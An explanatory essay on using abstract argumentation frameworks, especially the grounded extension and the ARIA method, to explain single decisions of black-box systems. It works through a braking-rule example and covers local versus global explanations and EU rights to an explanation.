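# Explaining a single decision of a black-box system with an argumentation framework

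## What a black box is and how an argument graph is evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for what a computer system does. Much of the work concerns systems that learning algorithms build from data, such as programs that grade credit applications or control vehicles, because these systems return an answer without giving reasons for it. One family of methods borrows from formal argumentation, a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that treats reasons as points in a graph and draws an arrow wherever one reason counts against another. If a car brakes at a particular moment, for example, a person can use such a graph to see which features of the situation counted for braking, which counted against it, and how the conflict was resolved.

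### Classifiers, agents and black boxes

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes it as b(x) = y, where x lists the features of the case (such as income, age and loan size) and y is one of a fixed set of labels (such as grant or refuse). A learning algorithm usually produces the function from past cases with known labels.

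An artificial agent does more than assign labels. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines it as an autonomous system that can perceive its environment, react to changes, pursue goals and interact with others. For the purpose of explanation, though, an agent is close to a classifier. An agent that learns by trial, error and numerical reward ends up with a policy, which is a function from the state it perceives to the action it takes. If we choose one action, called the tracked action, and check whether the agent took it in each recorded state, the agent looks from outside like a classifier with two labels, yes and no. *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) gives the example of an autonomous car that brakes or accelerates, but does not test a driving system.

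A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an outsider can observe but whose inner workings are unavailable or unreadable. Sometimes the owner keeps the workings secret. Guidotti and colleagues cite COMPAS, a commercial score for an offender's risk of committing another crime. In other cases the owner hides nothing, but the system is still unreadable, because people cannot find a reason they could follow in the numbers inside a deep neural network. Guidotti and colleagues also describe a classifier for images of wolves and huskies that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background, a fault that a correct label would not reveal.

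One remedy is to build a readable system from the start, which *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls explanation by design. The other is to leave the black box as it is and explain its outputs afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Alcaraz and colleagues take the post-hoc approach because a company may be unable to replace a system it has already deployed, or may find the replacement too expensive, and because they think readable systems often perform slightly worse.

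The explainer then works from a file of decision records, and *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes the task as reconstructing an explanation from them. Guidotti and colleagues name two conditions that affect how hard this is. The first is whether the explainer can query the black box at will, since a fixed file doesn't let them test what it would have done in a slightly different case. The second is whether the file includes every feature the black box uses. If one is missing, a reconstruction can at best name another feature that is correlated with it.

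Many after-the-fact methods build a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the black box. *Fairwashing* (2019) gives two examples: a decision tree that approximates the whole model, which provides a global explanation, and a linear model that approximates it only near one input, which provides a local explanation of that input's output. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate imitates the black box, as the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Accuracy instead compares outputs with the truth, so a faithful surrogate also reproduces the black box's mistakes. Suppose a black box with two labels is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 950. The surrogate's fidelity is 95 per cent, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85 per cent, if the black box was right in all 50 cases where they disagree, to 95 per cent, if it was wrong in all of them.

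### Arguments, attacks and defence

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduces the standard theory of argument graphs with an example. Two speakers, I and A, come from countries at war and dispute who is blocking negotiations. Speaker I blames A's government because it does not recognise I's. Speaker A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. Speaker I answers that A's is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. Dung applies the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", so I wins if the exchange stops there.

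Dung's step was to drop everything about these remarks except which one attacks which. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation between them; on paper it is a graph with arrows. The arguments have no inner structure. A sentence, a past case or a single feature value can each serve as one, and for that reason the framework can describe the behaviour of a classifier that never uttered a sentence. A few definitions then settle which arguments can stand together:

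- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung's phrase is that x is acceptable with respect to S.)
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
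- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, the one that lies inside all the others.

According to *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025), Dung meant the grounded extension to capture what a maximally sceptical reasoner should accept. Computing it requires a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The computation starts by applying F to the empty set ∅. Since ∅ contains no arguments that could counterattack, F(∅) consists of exactly the arguments that nothing attacks. The computation then applies F to each successive result until a round adds nothing new.

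The procedure stops on any finite graph, because a set defends everything its subsets defend, so no round loses a member. Every complete extension contains the result of each round, since it contains every argument it defends. The set at which the procedure stops is therefore the graph's unique smallest complete extension.

### Small graphs worked by hand

For example, in a chain of three arguments, c ("I have an umbrella") attacks b ("it is raining"), and b attacks a ("I stay dry").

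1. Nothing attacks c, so F(∅) = {c}.
2. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so {c} defends a. Nothing attacks c, so b has no defence. F({c}) = {a, c}.
3. F({a, c}) = {a, c}. The round adds nothing, and the grounded extension is {a, c}.

The same graph shows how the definitions differ. The set {a} is conflict-free but not admissible, because a does not counter b's attack. The set {c} is admissible but not complete, because it defends a but does not contain it. Alcaraz and colleagues use the rain and the umbrella to criticise explanations in the form of logical rules. The rule "if it is not raining or I have an umbrella, I won't get wet" is correct, but it does not show that the umbrella is irrelevant on a dry day. In the graph, the umbrella (c) affects the conclusion (a) only by attacking the rain (b), so it has no effect when b is removed.

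Two arguments can also attack each other, as in Dung's example about Richard Nixon. In one argument, Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and in the other, he is an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican. Both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅, and the procedure stops at once with an empty grounded extension. Each argument alone is still an admissible set, because it attacks its only attacker. The graph therefore has three complete extensions, ∅ and the two single-argument sets, of which ∅ is the smallest. A less cautious reasoner could use preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that are not contained in any larger admissible set. This graph has two, one for each argument.

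A third argument can break such a tie. In the quarrel between the two governments, I's opening remark i₁ and A's reply a attack each other, and I's last remark i₂ attacks a. Nothing attacks i₂, so F(∅) = {i₂}. This set defends i₁ against a, so applying F again gives {i₁, i₂}.

Defending an argument requires countering every attacker, as a four-argument graph from Alcaraz shows. In this graph, b and d both attack a, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Nothing attacks d, so it enters the grounded extension first. Then b enters, because d attacks its only attacker, c. Argument a stays out because nothing attacks d, so countering b alone would not be enough to defend a. The grounded extension is {b, d}.

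In these graphs, an argument can be outside the grounded extension for two reasons. In the chain, b is rejected because an accepted argument attacks it. No accepted argument attacks either Nixon argument, so both remain undecided. A method that checks only whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension cannot distinguish these cases, which matters when the argument stands for "the car braked".

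### Why the grounded extension suits an explanation

Alcaraz and colleagues choose the grounded extension for two reasons, the simpler being that every argument graph has exactly one. A graph can have several preferred extensions, as an example in a retrospective on Dung's paper shows (*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*). Argument A recommends one drug because the guidelines prescribe it, and B recommends another because a recent trial found it more effective. C objects that the trial rests on too little evidence, and D replies that other experts consider the evidence sufficient. A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. The preferred extensions are {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}, so a person who asked why the system recommended the first drug would have to be told that it depends on which extension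 one adopts. The grounded extension avoids this choice, but in this example it is the empty set, ∅.

Their other reason is speed. *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne, 2021) presents an algorithm that runs in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, so a graph twice the size takes about twice as long. This speed matters mainly because a program that looks for the graph that best fits a file of decisions has to evaluate a great many graphs.

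Another reason is that acceptance in the grounded extension always has a starting point. As *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) explains, an accepted argument either has no attacker or is defended, directly or through a series of defences, by arguments that have none. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* presents that series as a discussion game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent can win the game for an argument exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension, and one won game is enough to prove that it is. It is much less certain whether people understand a decision better when they see it in this form. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) counts the lack of user studies among the main gaps in the field.

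The grounded extension is cautious and can be empty. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that it is non-empty if and only if at least one argument has no attacker. Alcaraz accordingly warns that mutual attacks, self-attacks and cycles can produce unwanted results, and advises using preferred extensions for graphs that may contain them. But a graph can have several preferred extensions, so this brings back the problem of several answers. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) notes that the choice makes no difference for a finite graph without cycles, because other standard ways of selecting extensions give the same set as the grounded one.

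Whether an argument is accepted also depends on what the graph includes. If someone leaves out a good objection, the argument it would have defeated is accepted, even though the computation is correct.

*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes two additions to Dung's framework that recur in work on explanation. A bipolar framework adds a support relation to the attack relation, so that an argument can count directly in favour of another instead of only attacking its attackers. Researchers disagree about what support should mean, and different readings lead to different extensions. Other frameworks give each argument a numerical strength, often between 0 and 1, instead of classing it as in or out. An argument may start with a strength of its own, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower.

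### Deciding by arguments and explaining by arguments

Some systems use an argument graph to reach their decisions. Alcaraz describes Jiminy, an architecture in which software models of several interested parties supply arguments about a situation. For a smart home, these parties are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. An extension of the resulting graph determines which actions the agent may take. Rago and colleagues report a learning method by Ayoobi and others that normally selects its action from the grounded extension. Čyras and colleagues call explanations of such systems intrinsic. Because the system uses the graph to decide, showing someone the graph shows them how the decision came about.

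AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and others, is a less clear-cut case. It uses argument graphs to evaluate each action while an agent is learning, and the result becomes part of the reward. One suggested formula computes the fraction of accepted arguments relevant to a moral value that favour the action. After training, the agent acts on the values it has learned, without consulting a graph. The arguments shaped its behaviour but do not produce its individual actions, so an observer who wants a reason for a given action faces a black box again.

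If a system does not use argumentation, someone has to build the argument graph afterwards. Čyras and colleagues distinguish complete graphs from approximate ones. A complete graph matches the original system exactly, as when researchers translate a scheduling problem into a framework whose extensions correspond one to one with the acceptable schedules. An approximate graph captures only part of the original, which is the usual situation with neural networks. ARIA, the method of Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, learns its graph from the black box's recorded behaviour without looking inside it, so the two are not guaranteed to agree on a given input. Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc therefore allow the graph to justify a decision only if it gives the same output as the black box did. If the black box was wrong and the graph gives the same wrong output, the graph can still supply a reason for the decision.

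## Why one decision needs a different explanation from the whole model

The graph that ARIA learns covers every decision in a file, but a passenger who lurched forward when the car braked wants an explanation of that one decision. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues formally defines explaining a model and explaining one of its outputs as separate problems.

### Explaining the model and explaining one outcome

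Let b be the black box and D a set of records. To explain the model, a method f has to find a readable predictor c_g that imitates b over all inputs, and a function ε_g has to turn that predictor into a set of explanations E:

f(b, D) = c_g and ε_g(c_g) = E

To explain one outcome, the method has to find a readable predictor c_l, and a function ε_l has to return an explanation e of the output for one input x:

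f(b, D) = c_l and ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e

Only the definition for one outcome includes the input x, so the surrogate has to be accurate just around x. If the surrogate is a decision tree, E could be the whole tree and e the single path that x follows through it.

The local problem should also be easier if the decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the output switches, is simple near the input in question. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, assume that this boundary can be arbitrarily complicated over all inputs but is probably simple near any given one. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* argues that a black box with a complicated boundary around every training case has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned the accidents of its training data and will do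 badly on new cases. This is a reason to expect a simple boundary around many cases, but a weaker reason to expect one around the particular case that somebody is asking about, so a method still has to check its fidelity near that input.

### One braking rule, eight situations

Suppose a car brakes if a pedestrian is ahead and no barrier separates the pedestrian from the car, or if the gap to the car in front is short. An outsider would see only whether the car brakes, but we invented this rule for illustration, so we can check any explanation against it.

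Three facts with two values each make eight situations. The last column lists every fact that would reverse the decision if only that fact changed.

| Pedestrian ahead | Barrier between | Gap | Decision | Single changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | long | no braking | pedestrian, gap |
| no | yes | long | no braking | gap |
| yes | no | long | brake | pedestrian, barrier |
| yes | yes | long | no braking | barrier, gap |
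| no | no | short | brake | gap |
| no | yes | short | brake | gap |
| yes | no | short | brake | none |
| yes | yes | short | brake | gap |

Changing only the gap reverses the decision in six of the eight situations, while changing only the pedestrian or only the barrier reverses it in two each. If all eight situations have equal weight, a fair summary of the car's behaviour is that the gap matters most.

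That summary is the wrong explanation when the car braked with a pedestrian ahead, no barrier and a long gap. The car braked because nothing stood between it and the pedestrian. The gap is not part of the reason, since the car would have braked whether it was long or short. When there is a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, the gap is the whole reason, because the barrier stops the pedestrian from being a reason to brake.

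The case with a pedestrian, no barrier and a short gap is harder to explain. The car has two reasons to brake and each is enough, so no single change would have prevented the braking. The gap would have had to be longer, and there would also have had to be either a barrier or no pedestrian. A method that tests one change at a time finds no explanation, even though this decision has more support than any other in the table. To handle such cases, a local explanation method has to look for sets of facts that are sufficient for the decision.

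The global ranking also depends on how often each situation occurs. On a school street that always has a pedestrian ahead and a long gap, only two rows of the table remain. Changing the barrier reverses the decision in both, and changing the gap reverses it in one, so the barrier is now the most important fact. But the reason for braking in front of an unprotected pedestrian is the same on either road.

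### Reviewing an incident and approving a system

If another driver runs into the back of the car after it brakes, an investigator needs the reason for that one decision. A local explanation can supply it, for example that the car braked for an unprotected pedestrian. The investigator can then ask whether a pedestrian was there or a sensor gave a false reading. But the explanation reveals little about the rest of the car's behaviour. The investigator still doesn't know, for instance, that a short gap would also make the car brake.

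A regulator or manufacturer deciding whether to approve the car has no incident to explain yet. They want to know how the car behaves in general, for example whether it always brakes for an unprotected pedestrian, and a few explained decisions cannot settle that. They need a global account, but it may leave out something important to stay readable. The surrogate "brake exactly when the gap is short" agrees with the car in seven of the eight situations, a fidelity of 87.5 per cent. It is wrong only when there is a pedestrian, no barrier and a long gap, which is probably the situation the regulator cares about most. *Open the Black Box* similarly finds that global rule models are often either too simple to be accurate or too complex to read.

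Local explanations have some use before a system is released. The 2018 paper on local rules by Guidotti and colleagues mentions a company that stress-tests a component of its product, which it can query as often as it likes. Explaining the outputs can reveal a bad reason behind a good decision, but only in the situations the company thought to test.

Some faults are invisible in any single case. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues reports that journalists at ProPublica found that the COMPAS reoffending score rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. Nobody could find this difference in rates by reading the explanation of one score, but one explanation can still give a warning. In an example from the COMPAS data in the Guidotti and colleagues paper on local rules, the reasons for a high-risk label are that the person is 39 or younger,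 African-American and a recidivist, and a different race would have changed the label. Anyone who reads this knows that race affected one result and has good reason to check how many others it affected.

### Whether local explanations add up to a global one

If local explanations are easier to find and global ones are sometimes necessary, one option is to build the global one out of local ones. *Open the Black Box* proposes this as a research direction called "local-first". A program explains the black box's output for every record in the training data, then repeatedly merges similar explanations until a small set remains. The proposal assumes that similar cases have similar explanations, which again seems plausible for a black box that hasn't overfitted.

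The merger can recover the braking rule exactly. For each of the five situations in which the car brakes, we list the smallest sets of facts that are enough for braking whatever the other facts are. The situation with an unprotected pedestrian and a long gap gives "pedestrian and no barrier". The other four give "gap short", and one of them also gives "pedestrian and no barrier". Removing the duplicates leaves two conditions, and joining them with "or" gives the car's rule.

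This success depends on having the right records. Suppose that the file contains no case of a pedestrian with no barrier and a long gap, and that the method reports only the gap when there are two reasons to brake. Merging the local explanations then produces the same misleading rule as before, "brake when the gap is short", even though each explanation was true. For most real systems, the records also can't cover every situation, since 30 yes-or-no facts make more than a billion situations.

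It also matters how far each local explanation holds. When there is no pedestrian, no barrier and a long gap, the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian or the gap is short" correctly predicts the car's decision. It stays correct after any one of these facts changes, so it is an accurate local surrogate. But with a pedestrian behind a barrier and a long gap, which is two changes away, it wrongly predicts braking. A program that merges such rules has to record where each one applies, and it needs a way to settle conflicts. Guidotti and colleagues note in their survey that one case can satisfy several rules with different outputs. One remedy is to order the rules and use the first that fits, but then a reader can't understand a rule without looking at those before it.

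Merging can even add claims that none of the local explanations made. *Open the Black Box* gives an example in which a bank refuses credit under two rules:

- the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance is at most 300;
- the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance is at most 200.

The proposed generalisation replaces the numbers with a parameter a between 200 and 300, so that the bank refuses credit if the credit balance is at most a and the checking balance is at most 500 − a. This may reflect something real, such as a hidden limit on the two balances together. But a customer with 250 in each account satisfies the new rule (take a = 250) and neither of the old ones. Someone would have to query the black box to find out whether it would refuse that customer.

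Adding up importance scores is simpler than merging rules, but it loses more information. For example, the braking rule's counts of six, two and two would be the same for a car that brakes if the gap is short, or if there is a barrier and no pedestrian. That car would drive on towards an unprotected pedestrian whenever the gap was long. So local explanations can be combined into a global one if they state sufficient conditions and cover enough cases, and if someone tests the result against the black box, preferably on cases that no local explanation covered.

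### Contesting a decision

A person who objects to a refused loan is disputing one decision, though the fault may lie in the whole system. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates appeals from audits. The person affected brings an appeal, which may lead to a local change, and an outside body carries out an audit, which may lead to a global one.

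For an appeal, it helps to know both why the decision was made and what would have changed it. LORE, a method from Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 paper on local rules, aims to provide both. It generates artificial cases close to the real one, half chosen to get the same output from the black box and half to get the opposite, and learns a small decision tree from them. The real case's path through the tree becomes the reason for the decision. Nearby paths that end in the opposite output become counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different.

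In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The system refuses because the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. One counterfactual is an applicant over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another is an applicant with a clerk's job and a car. Knowing this, the applicant can point out that the lender has the wrong age on file, ask for a smaller loan, or object that owning a car should not affect the decision.

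That last objection goes beyond explanation. Dignum and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that it was acceptable under the relevant laws and policies. "We took your age into account" may accurately explain a refused loan, but it does not justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to add, for instance, that its policy requires the loan to end before the applicant retires. A more faithful surrogate would not provide this justification, because the standard for judging the decision comes from outside the black box.

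Dignum and colleagues propose running an appeal as a formal argument between the applicant and a representative of the lender. Their examples fit together into one dispute. The lender asserts that the loan should be refused, and the applicant asserts the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The lender argues that the applicant is over 18 and so cannot have a youth loan. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can have one, and the lender answers with an identity card showing that the applicant is 26.

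In this scheme, a bare assertion is the weakest argument and one based on an observed fact, such as the date on the card, is the strongest. The ranking of the others depends on context, such as an explicit exception in the loan conditions. Each successful reply changes whether the accepted arguments support the decision, and the side that runs out of strong enough replies loses, much as in Dung's example of the two quarrelling governments. An applicant can also object that the lender approved someone with the same characteristics, but this requires knowing about other people's decisions, which an explanation of the applicant's own decision will not include.

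Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, think that argumentation is better suited than other methods to meeting legal demands for transparency, because legal conclusions, like those reached through argumentation, can be challenged and can give way to exceptions. Their case rests mainly on this resemblance, and they list testing such explanations in judicial settings as an open challenge.

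### The legal right to an explanation in the European Union

Two European laws give people a right to information about individual decisions. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disagreed about whether this gave people a right to an explanation.

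In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of that particular decision. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although her actual profile had led to the opposite conclusion.

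According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to enable people to contest decisions, so they must be able to understand the reasons. The organisation responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It cannot just provide a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactuals that LORE produces.

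The "actually applied" requirement is harder for post-hoc methods to meet. A surrogate can give the same output as the black box for a different reason, as the rule "brake when the gap is short" does for a car with two reasons to brake. An organisation that relies on a surrogate would therefore need some evidence that the surrogate describes the real procedure, and the person affected would need a way to check. In the Austrian case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose a year's worth of other scores from the same calculation, because the customer could not verify the explanation of her own score without them.

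Companies may object that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that they must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret. The 2018 paper on local rules calls unlimited querying of the black box "certainly the case" in court proceedings, but this customer was still trying to enforce a final judgment from October 2019 when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

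The newer right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that an organisation makes based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this one can apply when a person made the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

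The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amending law known as the AI Omnibus left it unchanged. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), neither amends nor postpones Article 86, so on paper the right already applies. But it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. An organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

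Even after that date, many systems may still not be covered by the right. For high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules apply, the amended Article 111 extends the Act to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

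## From a general argument graph to the graph of one situation

ARIA explains a single decision using a universal graph, which covers all decisions. A search program learns this graph from a file of recorded decisions. When somebody asks about a particular decision, a much simpler step cuts the universal graph down to the facts of that situation. The explanation comes from the resulting contextual graph.

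### The nodes of the universal graph

Each record in the file lists what the black box perceived and whether it took the tracked action. Almost every node of the universal graph stands for an attribute with one of its values, such as "gap = short", and an arrow between two nodes is an attack. The values can be raw readings or broader categories. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that an expert could replace a rather arbitrary node such as "size = 3.5 cm" with "size = small", which would cover anything under 5 cm. The broader node applies to many more situations, and a reader can tell what it means.

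*A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (2023) uses the same material to build argumentative decision graphs, in which every argument has one feature value as its premise and either a value of the target variable as its conclusion or no conclusion. "Pedestrian ahead" could then be an argument with the conclusion "brake", while "barrier between" could be an argument with no conclusion that only attacks the pedestrian argument. ARIA's fact nodes have no conclusions, so the arrows alone determine which way a fact counts. ARIA needs two special nodes for this.

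The graph has two special nodes. The target, τ, stands for the tracked action. According to the graph, the black box takes the action if τ is in the grounded extension and does not take it otherwise. The other node, λ, corresponds to no fact and can attack only τ.

λ attacks the target τ, which makes not braking the default. A fact that attacks λ defends τ, so it counts as a reason to brake. Without λ, no fact could support braking, because arguments in Dung's framework can only attack. The car would also brake by default, because a target without attackers is automatically accepted.

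Alcaraz and colleagues credit this way of expressing support to *Meta-argumentation modelling I*, by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, which combines Dung's theory with relations other than attack. In *Support in abstract argumentation*, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues also model support by adding arguments, so that they can reuse the properties of Dung's attack-only graphs.

Support through λ is weaker than the support relation in a bipolar framework, and Alcaraz notes that the two differ. In the bipolar version of ARIA in his thesis, one accepted supporter is enough to bring the target into the extension, even if an accepted argument attacks the target. A fact that attacks λ only removes λ's attack on τ, so τ still stays out of the extension if another accepted fact attacks it directly.

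The universal graph shows how each fact can influence the decision, but it does not yet justify any decision. It can contain both "gap = short" and "gap = long", although no situation has both. Computing its grounded extension would treat every fact in it as true at once. Alcaraz and colleagues therefore describe the universal graph as merely inspired by argumentation frameworks, and they compute an extension only after cutting it down.

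### The cut, the verdict and the comparison

Given a universal graph and a decision to explain, the procedure has four steps.

1. List the facts, meaning the value that each attribute has in this situation.
2. Delete every node whose attribute and value are not among the facts, along with its arrows. Keep τ and λ in any case.
3. Compute the grounded extension of what remains and check whether it contains τ.
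4. Compare this verdict with what the black box actually did, and use the graph for an explanation only if they agree.

The deletion can make the graph much smaller. If each attribute has one value at a time, the contextual graph has at most one node per attribute, plus τ and λ. With 20 attributes of five values each, the universal graph could have 102 nodes, but a contextual graph could have at most 22.

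### Three braking situations

As a graph, our rule of braking for an unprotected pedestrian or a short gap needs only five nodes and four attacks:

- λ attacks "brake", which is the target;
- "pedestrian" attacks λ;
- "short gap" attacks λ;
- "barrier" attacks "pedestrian".

We drew this graph by hand from a rule we already knew, whereas ARIA would have to find one by searching through recorded decisions. The graph has no nodes for "no pedestrian", "no barrier" or "long gap", because the rule works without them.

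Suppose first that there is a pedestrian, no barrier and a long gap. Deleting "barrier" and "short gap" leaves a chain in which "pedestrian" attacks λ and λ attacks "brake", as in the example with the umbrella and the rain. Nothing attacks "pedestrian", and it defends "brake" against λ, so the grounded extension is {pedestrian, brake}. The verdict is that the car brakes.

If there is also a barrier, the chain becomes one node longer. "Barrier" has no attacker, so it enters the grounded extension first. It defends λ by attacking "pedestrian", the only attacker of λ. The grounded extension is therefore {barrier, λ}. Because λ attacks the target "brake", the target stays out of the extension and the car does not brake. Whenever λ is accepted in this way, no reason for the action has been accepted.

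When there is a pedestrian, a barrier and a short gap, the cut deletes nothing. "Barrier" and "short gap" have no attackers, so both enter the grounded extension immediately. "Short gap" attacks λ and so defends "brake", while "barrier" keeps "pedestrian" out. The grounded extension is therefore {barrier, short gap, brake}. The car brakes because of the gap, and the pedestrian is not part of the reason.

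This last graph still shows the rejected pedestrian, with an arrow pointing to it from the barrier. An investigator who asks whether the car braked for the pedestrian can see that there was a pedestrian, but that the barrier defeated that reason for braking. The rule "the gap was short" alone wouldn't show this. A fact can therefore be missing from the explanation because it didn't hold, in which case its node is gone, or because another fact defeated it, in which case its node remains.

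The graph also gives the right verdict in the other five situations that the three facts allow. For instance, when none of the facts holds, only λ and "brake" remain, and λ wins.

Where an arrow ends can change the verdict. Suppose "barrier" attacked "brake" directly instead of "pedestrian". The verdict would still be right for a pedestrian with a long gap, with or without a barrier. But with a barrier and a short gap, the car would no longer brake, because "short gap" can defeat λ but not "barrier". An attack on the target blocks the action whatever other reasons there are for it, instead of cancelling only one reason. This error would be dangerous, and someone checking the graph could trace it to a single arrow.

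### When the verdict and the black box disagree

The comparison in the last step determines whether the graph can help explain why the car braked or didn't brake. It can if τ is accepted and the car braked, or if τ is not accepted and the car didn't brake. In the other two cases, the graph gives the wrong output for this situation and cannot justify what the car did.

The misleading rule "brake exactly when the gap is short" gives a graph with only two attacks, from "short gap" to λ and from λ to "brake". With an unprotected pedestrian and a long gap, the cut deletes "short gap", so λ is accepted and the verdict is "no braking". The car did brake in this situation, so comparing the verdict with the car's decision shows that the graph should be discarded. Without that comparison, somebody could use the graph to explain why the car did not brake.

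This avoids giving the passenger a false explanation, but it leaves the decision unexplained, and that may be the decision people most want to understand. Even when the two match, the black box's decision may have had a different basis.

Alcaraz and colleagues recommend comparing the graph's action with the black box's even when someone uses the graph to check a system before it is deployed. They could inspect the universal graph alone, but if the two actions differ, the graph's explanation might not be accurate. The comparison requires access to the black box or to a record of what it did in that situation, because the graph alone can only give a prediction.

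### Explaining why a car is a good buy

Alcaraz and colleagues' worked example is about buying a car. It is inspired by a public dataset in which each car has six attributes and one of four grades: unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good. The target τ stands for "very good". The car in the example has a high safety rating, low maintenance costs, a medium price, three doors, at least five seats and a medium-sized boot.

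The dataset grades this car as very good. This grade is the output to be explained, so we don't use it to cut down the graph. Afterwards, we compare it with the verdict on τ.

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude from the contextual graph that the medium buying cost attacks λ and so supports the top grade. They also conclude that high safety was not sufficient for this grade without a medium luggage boot, and that the car needed at least five seats because it has only three doors. The reason they later extract from this graph includes the buying cost, the boot and the seats, but not safety.

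The remark about the seats is a claim about a different car. If we delete "seats = 5 or more" from the contextual graph, we get a car with no number of seats, whereas a real alternative would have, say, four. If the universal graph has a node for "seats = 4", that node would enter the new contextual graph and bring its own attacks. To find out what the graph predicts for a four-seat car, we therefore have to return to the universal graph and cut it again using the new facts. In the braking graph, deleting "short gap" is enough because "long gap" has no node.

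The example also shows that a negative verdict can reveal little. If τ is not in the extension, the car could be good, acceptable or unacceptable, and a graph for "very good" does not show which. The same problem arises for an agent with more than two actions, since a reason not to brake is not necessarily a reason to accelerate. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting all the actions in one graph, which could then use information about which actions the agent prefers to others in certain situations.

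### When the absence of a fact is itself a reason

After the cut, a fact that doesn't hold has no node and cannot attack anything. This is not a problem for the braking rule, because without a barrier the pedestrian remains a reason to brake. It is harder to handle other rules, such as one for a stair light with two switches, which may be on when exactly one switch is up and off otherwise. The first switch being up is then a reason for the light to be on if the second is down, but off if the second is up.

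Alcaraz and colleagues discuss this kind of rule in general terms. The target should be accepted if exactly one of two facts, a and b, holds. Let node A be present when a holds and node B when b holds. They say that no graph can represent the rule with these nodes alone, unless it duplicates them. They do not print a proof, but a short one is possible:

- When neither fact holds, only λ and τ remain. The target must stay out, so λ has to attack it.
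- When only a holds, the target must be accepted, so A has to attack λ and must not attack τ. The same goes for B when only b holds.
- When both hold, ARIA allows at most one of A and B to attack the other. At least one of them therefore survives and defeats λ, and the target is accepted when it should not be.

Duplication solves the problem by giving each fact two nodes. One copy of A attacks λ, and the other attacks the copy of B that attacks λ. Likewise, one copy of B attacks λ, and the other attacks the copy of A that attacks λ. When both facts hold, each defeats the other's attack on λ, so λ is accepted. But ARIA creates only one node for each attribute-value pair.

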